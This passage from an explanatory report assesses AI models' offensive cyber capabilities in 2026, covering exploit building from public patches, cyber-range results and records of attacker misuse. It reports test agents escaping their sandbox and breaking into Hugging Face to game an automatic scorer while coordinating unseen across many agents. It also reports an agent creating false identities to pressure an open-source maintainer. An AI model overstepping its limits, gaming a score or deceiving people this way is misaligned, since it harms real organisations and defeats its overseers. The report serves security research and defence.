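GLM-5.3 was still a large advance for an open-weight model. In September, CAISI ranked it above every other open-weight model at hacking, Vonk reports. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, published an evaluation that found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

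Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on a task closer to what an attacker would do. A researcher had it work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. In a second session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

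Anthropic chose to describe these two sessions, so they don't give a success rate. The hour of attention also came from a professional who knew how to set up the task and could recognise a useful result. A beginner would probably need longer, or might miss a promising lead. But the sessions show that an expert's time no longer has to be the main resource needed to develop an exploit.

### The patch gap

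Writing an exploit is easier for a model when someone else has already found the flaw, as in the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Open-source programs are especially exposed because a fix often appears in the public code before the developers release the new version.

Attackers have long exploited flaws that already have a fix, known as "N-day" flaws, but doing so used to take a specialist. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a June 2026 Anthropic study, describes building the exploit as the step most limited by the shortage of these specialists. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes without help. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each Windows exploit gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer.

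Anthropic's public models could also do some of this when its researchers switched off the safeguards, but they built fewer exploits. Keeping source code secret therefore doesn't close the patch gap, although it may slow down weaker models.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the gap between a security fix becoming public and reaching the stable version of the software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each test, GLM-5.3 got one version of Firefox, simple tools and whatever information was public by that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then gave it no more help.

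Mozilla tries to make security fixes hard to spot by describing them in the public code as ordinary improvements and leaving out the details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). GLM-5.3 recognised the fixes anyway and selected which ones to use on its own. The goal was a web page that would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

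It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

Even someone who installed each version on the day it came out would have been exposed, because fixes for the next version were already public. With six versions in 40 days, a new one arrived about once a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed two days to build an exploit would on average have had four or five days to use it before the next version appeared. At Marrowby, where updates can wait for weeks, the attacker would have had much longer.

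GLM-5.3 succeeded six times out of six, but the attacks were not independent of one another. The fixes alone did not give the model a complete attack, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. According to a Russian-language summary of the study, the model rediscovered this flaw each time. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0, released on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder in future. A model attacking Firefox 159 would need to find a replacement flaw, and the six successes don't show how long that would take.

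The $1,000 also leaves out much of what Epoch AI spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have some of these costs too, but it could skip whatever was needed only for a clean experiment, and it could reuse a working set-up for each new release.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the stable version more quickly. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow when a model can build an exploit in under two days. The researchers do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

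### Why Chrome held

Epoch AI tried similar attacks on Chrome, but none worked. It spent about $100,000 on computing, roughly the cost of a hundred successful Firefox attacks.

The experiment doesn't establish why GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome. The best clue is that it got past Firefox's remaining protections because it kept finding the same second, unpublished flaw. It may have found nothing comparable in Chrome. If so, its skill at reading fixes carried over to Chrome but wasn't enough on its own. Chrome's protections may also be harder to get through in general, but one failed campaign can't show which explanation is right.

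GLM-5.3's ExploitBench results, which come from part of Chrome, cover less of an attack than the Epoch AI test it failed. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and stops at control of a browser tab, while Epoch AI's test required the model to pick out the flaw itself and then reach a file on the computer. Anthropic's $20.40 session also started from a known Chrome flaw and had some human guidance. Judging by the ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 can evidently do parts of the job on Chrome, at least some of the time.

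Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the result, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate because of its early benchmark results. For now, the evidence suggests that the cost of an attack can differ by a factor of at least a hundred between two browsers that do the same job.

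### When a 12% success rate is enough

GLM-5.3 failed in 88% of its ExploitBench attempts in Anthropic's test. A person with that record would not last long in most jobs, but an attacker can run a model again and keep only the attempt that worked. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt produces a working exploit, is 12%, five attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success, ten give 72%, and twenty give 92%. If each attempt cost $20, the attacker would pay about $170 on average for a working exploit.

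Making many attempts only works if the attacker can easily tell which ones failed. To test an exploit, the attacker can put a marked file on a test computer, open the web page and see whether the file arrives. A program can repeat this test for hundreds of attempts overnight. The attacker needs only one success, since the same exploit may work on everyone who uses that version of the browser. The 12% is the success rate for building the exploit, not the share of victims it would work on.

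Finding flaws is less convenient because experts have to check the results. If an expert needed half an hour for each of the 759 crashes in the CyberGym paper, it would take about 380 hours to identify nine real flaws. Running the model more often would only add more crashes to check. Better automatic checks would help attackers, as they already help defenders. Digital Watch reports that the researchers who worked with Mozilla stressed the value of programs that test whether a proposed fix removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

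The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally difficult, which is surely wrong. Anthropic's 410 attempts come to ten for each of the 41 flaws if the researchers spread them evenly. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could then have come from only five flaws that it exploited every time, in which case more attempts at the other 36 would have wasted money. If it instead had the same 12% chance on every flaw, it would have exploited about 30 of the 41 at least once. The true number is probably between five and 30, and an attacker who needs one particular flaw can't tell in advance whether the model can exploit it.

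An attacker may also be unable to drop a difficult flaw and try an easier one at another company. A group that wants to get into Marrowby, rather than just any company, has to work with the software Marrowby uses. If that software is a fully updated Chrome, Epoch AI's result suggests that even a hundred times the Firefox budget may not be enough.

Repeated attempts are most useful on the attacker's own computers, where failure has no consequences. On Marrowby's network, a failed attempt might crash a server or set off an alarm, and at a 12% success rate the attacker would fail about seven times for every success.

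## Can an AI model carry out a whole intrusion in tests?

The strongest AI models can now take over a simulated company network without human help. In November 2026, an OpenAI model did so in all 12 of its runs on the hardest test network that the UK's AISI had built, but nobody was defending that network. The best evidence about defended networks comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test.

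### What a cyber range tests

A cyber range tests a model on a whole network, with user accounts, shared files, security settings and a target deep inside, whereas ExploitBench tests it on one flaw in one program. On a copy of Marrowby's network, the model might start on the dispatcher's computer and have to reach the payroll. A password from one machine might work only on another that the model finds hours later. The model has to keep track of what it has learned, recognise dead ends and go back to things it saw earlier.

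As in building an exploit, the chance of failure grows with each step, but an intrusion takes many more steps. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network, has 32 steps. A model that got each one right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would finish about one run in five. Real agents can retry a failed step, but only if they notice that it failed.

A model can be good at single tasks and still fail at a whole attack. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks but at first completed The Last Ones, a whole-attack test, in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The contrast was sharper for the open-weight GLM-5.2. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that GLM-5.2 showed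 about as much technical depth on short tasks as the closed models in the comparison but solved none of the long scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on those. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 mainly lacked the ability to keep going through a long chain of dependent steps.

A model that completes a range has still carried out only part of an attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the ranges test what an attacker does after gaining access to the network. In the Marrowby case, such a test would leave out deceiving the clerk at the start and collecting the ransom at the end.

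### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI first used its ranges to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It gave them The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that results rose "log-linearly" with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off. As a formula, the average number of completed steps *s* is roughly

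*s* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*T*)

where *T* is the number of tokens the model uses, and *a* and *b* are numbers that differ between models. Every tenfold increase in tokens then adds the same number of steps, *b*. If a model gets four steps further with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, it needs a billion to get another four. At the $85 that AISI paid per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, a billion tokens would cost about $850. An attacker can buy some extra progress this way, but each further step costs more than the last, and a newer model may be the cheaper option.

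In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version succeeded in six of ten and was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI noted that ability can jump between versions of one model without a new release. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

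| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
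| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had planted a way through it. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

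In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) says the network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The models started without a password for any of the sections and had to gain administrator control of the research section's Windows computers. AISI gave them that goal and no further guidance. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

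GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but within a few model generations OpenAI's models were succeeding every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

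AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI also gives that rating to models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Irregular was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular probably set different standards for "hardened", since AISI left out some protections that Zero Energy could have had.

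### What the test networks lack

Most cyber ranges have no defenders to notice an alarm and disconnect the attacker, so a model can take easily detected actions and lose only time and tokens.

The news site The Record reported that in April AISI judged Mythos Preview able to attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had network access. AISI stressed that its ranges were simpler than real networks and easier to break into. Zero Energy is closer to a real network because its security software can block some actions automatically, but Zorz notes that it had no security team or AI system to respond to an attack.

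The lack of defenders matters because a range without them mainly tests network attacks and hardly tests avoiding detection, and models don't seem to be improving at both equally fast. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A configuration error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards.

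In other respects the range may be harder to attack than a typical company. It had no forgotten old systems and no employees who might open the wrong attachment. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which have their own weaknesses and protections. AISI thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or a person guiding them could each improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

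### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test that CAISI also used for GLM-5.3. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models left the test environment and reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended.

They then broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, took passwords and keys for other internal services, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from running code on one worker to high-level control in several clusters in less than 13 hours. People find this stage of an intrusion slow and uncertain, and the agents did it in a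 real company's network rather than one designed as a puzzle.

The agents divided the work among themselves without any person having planned it. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, send two of its staff and a contractor from another research group to examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments.

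Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face either. A mistake in the test had made the task impossible for many of them, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The incident shows that the agents could choose a target and pursue it for days, but not whether they could carry out the parts of a crime that come after the theft.

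METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The two reports agree on the main course of events.

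Few attackers could have copied the attack at the time. The research model, which carried out most of it, was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never released the model and has since restricted access to it. The cost of running so many agents would also deter many criminals. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 700 runs would come to about $118,000.

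GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public in a version with safeguards, achieved less. One of its agents repeated an exploit that another agent had already used and ran code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems denied it wider access. The agents also altered a private copy of Hugging Face's code and proposed the change, but it never became part of a release.

The attacking agents gained high-level access before anyone stopped them, and it is unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the activity. But METR found that the attack wound down after many of the attacking agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

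OpenAI's response to its own alarms shows that detection is of little use unless someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and said there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

### Other tests that reached real people

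AISI had a similar incident a few days later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a range challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

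That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts had come close to working and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

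AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so unlike OpenAI's agents they had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible unless the agent went beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The incident is good evidence that agents will attempt this kind of deception without being asked, but much weaker evidence that they can succeed, because every serious attempt failed.

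Anthropic reported incidents of its own. Martin writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

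### How close this comes to what an attacker can use

There is evidence against some commentators' suspicion, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and AISI has no model to sell.

Other doubts are better founded. The incidents may show careless testing and security more than any new ability to attack. The testers had switched safeguards off on purpose, and AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet. Martin notes that in most of that summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. The Hugging Face agents did this too.

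Ordinary methods are enough for many attacks, though, because real networks have common weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing all used familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents that broke into Hugging Face used more than exposed passwords. They also exploited vulnerabilities in the company's systems, and OpenAI says some of the flaws they used elsewhere in the operation were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet one of its agents ran code inside Hugging Face with the help of another agent's discovery. A model that can't break into a hardened range may still be dangerous to a company with weaker defences.

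The missing safeguards matter a great deal for hosted models, because OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have classified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, so an ordinary customer should not be able to repeat it. But a test without safeguards is close to normal use for someone running an open-weight model on their own machines.

The remaining difference is in ability, though open-weight models have improved at long attacks since GLM-5.2. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June and was behind most of AISI's July incident. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so on this evidence the best open-weight model has not yet matched the two Astra models' results on Zero Energy.

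## What do the records of real misuse show attackers using AI for?

Attackers mostly use AI to prepare attacks. They ask models to write and disguise malware, research targets and draft deceptive messages, and usually carry out the attack themselves. A smaller number have the model carry out part of the attack, and reports of this rose sharply in 2026. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's study of banned accounts, a public database of reported attacks, and threat reports from Google and OpenAI. These sources all miss a lot of misuse, and they can't show what share of all cyberattacks involves AI.

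### What banned Claude users wanted

Guru and colleagues summarised what each of the 832 banned accounts had done, then matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE's catalogue. They counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

An "action" in this count may be only a request. If the group attacking Marrowby Freight asked for a program that copies files from a computer, the request would presumably count as collecting data, even if the group never ran the program.

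Attackers most often used AI to build tools. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help with this, and nearly all of those wanted malicious software. About 65% of accounts wanted to disguise files or code, 56% wanted to collect data from a victim's computer, and 55% wanted to weaken its defences. Overall, 84% of accounts wanted some way to avoid detection.

Far fewer people asked for help with the later steps of an attack. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, sending out stolen data and doing damage together made up 8.7% of all actions. Guru and colleagues also saw relatively little activity against cloud systems, which are common targets in real attacks.

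Attackers may prefer to do these riskier steps themselves. Or many of these people may never have broken into anything, and so had no network to move through. Anthropic's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The mix of requests changed slightly during the year. From the first six months to the second, tool building fell by 12% and phishing, the use of deceptive messages, fell by 8.6%. Looking up the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and automatic data theft rose by 6.2%. Both are mostly useful to someone who has already broken in.

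### How Anthropic scores risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the harm's actual or potential impact.

Security specialists often calculate risk by multiplication:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

This suits the question of whether an attack will succeed, because one missing ingredient is enough to stop it. Anthropic wanted to know which users deserved attention, so it added the parts instead:

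score = user's threat + model's contribution + impact

The score adds its three parts instead of multiplying them. Suppose a criminal gets working ransomware from a model but has not yet used it on anyone. If the parts were 30, 30 and 0 (invented numbers), adding them would give 60, while multiplying them would give zero. An investigator would want to find that account before there is a victim. Adding also flags a curious beginner who means no harm but ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. Because an account can score high even when one part is zero, the score does not predict success.

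Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score. Skill was originally part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation, 0.27. It also made no measurable difference whether people used the chat website, the programming interface or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

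Anthropic attributes this to the model supplying skill the user lacks, which lets beginners attempt work that used to need an expert. That is probably part of the explanation, but the score also rises when the user depends more on the model. An expert who needs little help may get a low score for the model's contribution and still be the greater danger to Marrowby. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to escape Anthropic's notice. The result is therefore good evidence that beginners can make worrying use of Claude, but only weak evidence that skill no longer matters in an attack.

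Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which weights such techniques heavily.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let the model link the steps of an attack together and act on its own.

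### Attacks that someone published

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public database of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. It covers many companies' models and draws on published reports by AI providers, security firms, governments and journalists. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says the database was meant to show how much attackers really use AI, and admits that it has missed some cases and got others wrong.

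On 17 November 2026 it held 289 cases, each with one of three grades of evidence:

- **Confirmed** (146 cases): the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as the provider's records or recovered prompts.
- **Strong** (110 cases): a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from what the attacker left behind, such as code that looks like a model's work.
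- **Suspected** (33 cases): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or it rests on the attacker's own claim.

The grades apply only to whether the attacker used AI. A case can be "confirmed" even if the AI made little difference, and some confirmed cases are failed attempts.

The database also records how much of the attack the AI carried out:

| Year | Reported cases | AI did attack work | Share |
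|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Of the 92 cases in the "attack work" column, the AI ran on its own in 25 and was semi-autonomous in 67. In the other 197 cases in the database, it only assisted a person. Miessler says AI was "running the attack" in the 2026 cases, which is too strong for most of them.

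Many of the early cases were frauds in which criminals imitated an executive's face or voice. The 2024 entries also include five state-linked groups that used ChatGPT. All five are dated February, and a single company announcement can produce a cluster like this. The yearly totals therefore depend partly on what investigators chose to publish and when.

### How uses changed in a year

Google's Threat Intelligence Group regularly reports on the AI misuse it has seen. It draws on records from Gemini, Google's AI model, and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The reports rarely give counts, but they show what was new to Google when each was published.

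In late 2025, a new development was malware that used an AI model while it ran. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that the Russian state group APT28 used such a program against Ukraine. The program used a model to write its commands instead of carrying a fixed list. Google considered another program of this type experimental because it was unfinished and could not yet break into a network.

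Most state groups used AI in more ordinary ways. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. North Korean hackers who posed as recruiters used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries. One Chinese group used it several days a week for research and help with code, though Gemini refused to help the group create forbidden tools. Google concluded that these groups were working faster but had not gained any "breakthrough capabilities".

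By May 2026, some groups had started giving AI longer tasks. That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used agent frameworks to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits. Google also found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. But research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses, as they are for ordinary customers.

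Google's September report described a criminal group, TeamPCP, that planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). CyberInsider reported that the AI agents corrected errors during the attack without constant human input and that the group got thousands of third-party credentials. A Chinese espionage group had tried to design an agent that could explore a target by itself, but Google saw no sign that it had succeeded. Google had also not yet seen anyone use AI to find and exploit zero-days in real targets entirely without human help.

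Two months later, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The agent exploited flaws that already had fixes (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), so the attack did not contradict Google's September finding about zero-days.

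In Google's reports, criminals had more success with AI agents than spies did. Google found that these tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. That may explain the difference, because being detected matters less to a thief who needs six hours of access than to a spy who wants to stay for a year. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is a clear exception, and other careful spies may have escaped notice.

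In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), as in its earlier reports, attackers still typically combined AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Agents have not replaced older methods either. TeamPCP's theft used known techniques, and Google thought the new part was how quickly and independently the agents had combined them.

Miessler also tracks 154 open-source agent frameworks that hackers can use, and had found 14 of them in real attacks by November 2026. Twenty-six groups had used those 14, and seven of the 14 had links to confirmed breaches. Most of the 154 had no recorded use by attackers, so a framework's existence is poor evidence that criminals have adopted it.

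### AI's part in each step

The table below compares these findings with the steps of an intrusion. The percentages come from Guru and colleagues. The last column is a rough judgement based on Anthropic's and Google's reports, because nobody has measured how much of each step AI does.

| Step | How often attackers use AI | How much of the work it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Very often, according to Google | Finds and summarises information; some groups have agents that scan targets |
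| Building tools | 69% of accounts | Writes and repairs code that a person has asked for |
| First entry | Often for deceptive messages; no good figure for exploits | Drafts and translates messages; in a few attacks, launches exploits |
| Avoiding detection | 84% of accounts | Mostly disguises code before the attack |
| Gaining privileges | 2.4% of actions | Mostly helps a person; in a few attacks, acts alone |
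| Lateral movement | 6.5% of accounts; 0.7% of actions | Mostly helps a person; in a few attacks, acts alone |
| Theft | 56% of accounts for collecting data; 2.8% of actions for sending it out | Mostly writes the programs; in a few attacks, chooses what to take |
| Damage | 2.8% of actions | Mostly writes the programs |
| Getting paid | No figure | Unknown |

The percentages for accounts can't be compared with those for actions, because an account counts once for a step no matter how often its user asked for help, while a single account can add many actions.

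### What the records miss

AI providers see only what happens on their own models. In February 2026, Google had noticed interest in malicious agents but had no evidence of their use in real attacks, although Anthropic had reported such an attack three months earlier. OpenAI found that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack. If the group attacking Marrowby built its tools with Claude and switched to another model once it was inside, Anthropic would see the tools but not any lateral movement.

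Refusals can cause attackers to switch to another provider's model. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model while Western services refused to help. The autonomous attacks failed, but the attacker's manual ones succeeded. The Western providers' records would contain only the refused requests.

A provider's records also depend on what its product is known for. Four in five accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code, which is made for writing software, so it is not surprising that so many users wanted help building tools. Google, whose Gemini is a more general assistant, found research and troubleshooting more common.

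Attackers can also hide from providers by running their own models or using stolen accounts. Google reported that prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This suggests many criminals still wanted hosted models, although a shortage of stolen accounts could also have raised prices.

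Investigators sometimes find attackers' own records. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reported that the security company SOCRadar had found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers held 8,257 AI messages, stolen login details and 46 versions of programs for scrambling victims' files. Such records can show misuse that an AI provider did not notice, but they come from attackers who were careless enough to leave a server open.

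Providers' records also show many attackers being careless. One Iranian state group left the address of its control server and an encryption key in a program it asked Gemini for help with. Google used that information to disrupt the group's campaign.

In Anthropic's study, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also point to growth in requests that suggest someone is already inside a network. That growth is only partial evidence of a real rise, because Anthropic may also have become better at spotting those requests.

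The public database misses attacks that nobody wrote up. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and Marrowby's managers might never learn that a model wrote the message that fooled their clerk. An agent that tries hundreds of commands in an hour is much easier to recognise as AI. AI-run attacks are also more newsworthy, so the database probably overrepresents them relative to attacks in which AI only helped.

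Many of its entries also rest on a single source. Of the 289 cases, 201 have one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 come only from other incident databases. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, researchers who work with one such database note that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that attackers use AI mainly to prepare. Anthropic and Google both reached it using different models and methods, and in about two-thirds of the database's cases AI only assisted a person. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement is much less certain because it comes from one provider, and some of the attackers who got that far may have used other models. The data also end in March 2026, before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out.

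There is also good evidence that AI-run attacks have gone from no recorded cases to a regular occurrence. Weak cases don't explain the increase. Even if all 33 "suspected" cases were 2026 attacks in which AI did attack work, removing them would leave 46 out of 144, or 32%, still twice the 2025 share. Google's reports show the same trend over the same period, and they draw partly on investigations at victims' companies, which don't rely on an AI provider's records.

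The 45% share for 2026 is less reliable than the count of 79 AI-run attacks. AI only assisted in the other 98 reported cases that year. If investigators had missed about 300 more cases like those, the true share would have been 16%, the same as in 2025. They could easily have missed that many, because using AI to write an email or fix some code had become too ordinary to report. So the records support a large rise in known AI-run attacks, but they don't show that AI runs nearly half of the attacks in which criminals use it.

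The rise in Anthropic's risk scores is weaker evidence, because better detection and changes in who used Claude could have contributed to it. The rise is consistent with the other records, but these sources are not fully independent, because the database includes cases that AI providers published.

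## What worked and what failed in real attacks that AI largely ran?

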